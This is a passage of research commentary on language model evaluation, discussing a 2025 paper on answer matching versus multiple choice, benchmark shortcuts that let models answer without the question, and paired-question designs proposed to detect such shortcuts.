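*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also finds that models can often answer popular multiple-choice benchmarks without the question. It proposes removing the options, so that the model writes its own answer and a second language model decides whether this matches a reference answer. The paper reports that multiple-choice scores agree poorly with human grading, as do the scores of a language-model judge that has no reference answer. Several models change rank under the new method.

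The paper attributes the shortcuts to "discriminative evaluation" and calls its alternative generative. Both terms describe the test, and the model's training stays the same. A model that writes a free answer cannot exploit patterns among options it never sees, but it can still exploit patterns in the question. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is", guessing it will work as well on a free-form test as on a multiple-choice one.

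If the condition in Asael and colleagues' proof holds, a question-scoring model with a uniform prior over the options should in principle lose the advantage that options-only prompts exploit. The reverse models that Zhang and colleagues tested without an answer prior already work this way, so researchers could test this by running them on the questions that options-only prompts get right and those they get wrong.

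Balepur and colleagues recommend writing test questions in pairs to measure directly whether a model uses the question. The two questions in a pair would share the same options but have different answers, such as "Which of these is not a planet?" and "Which of these is the largest?". A model that ignores the question makes the same choice both times, so it would score zero if only pairs with both answers correct were counted. The test would work for models that write an answer, select one or score the question.
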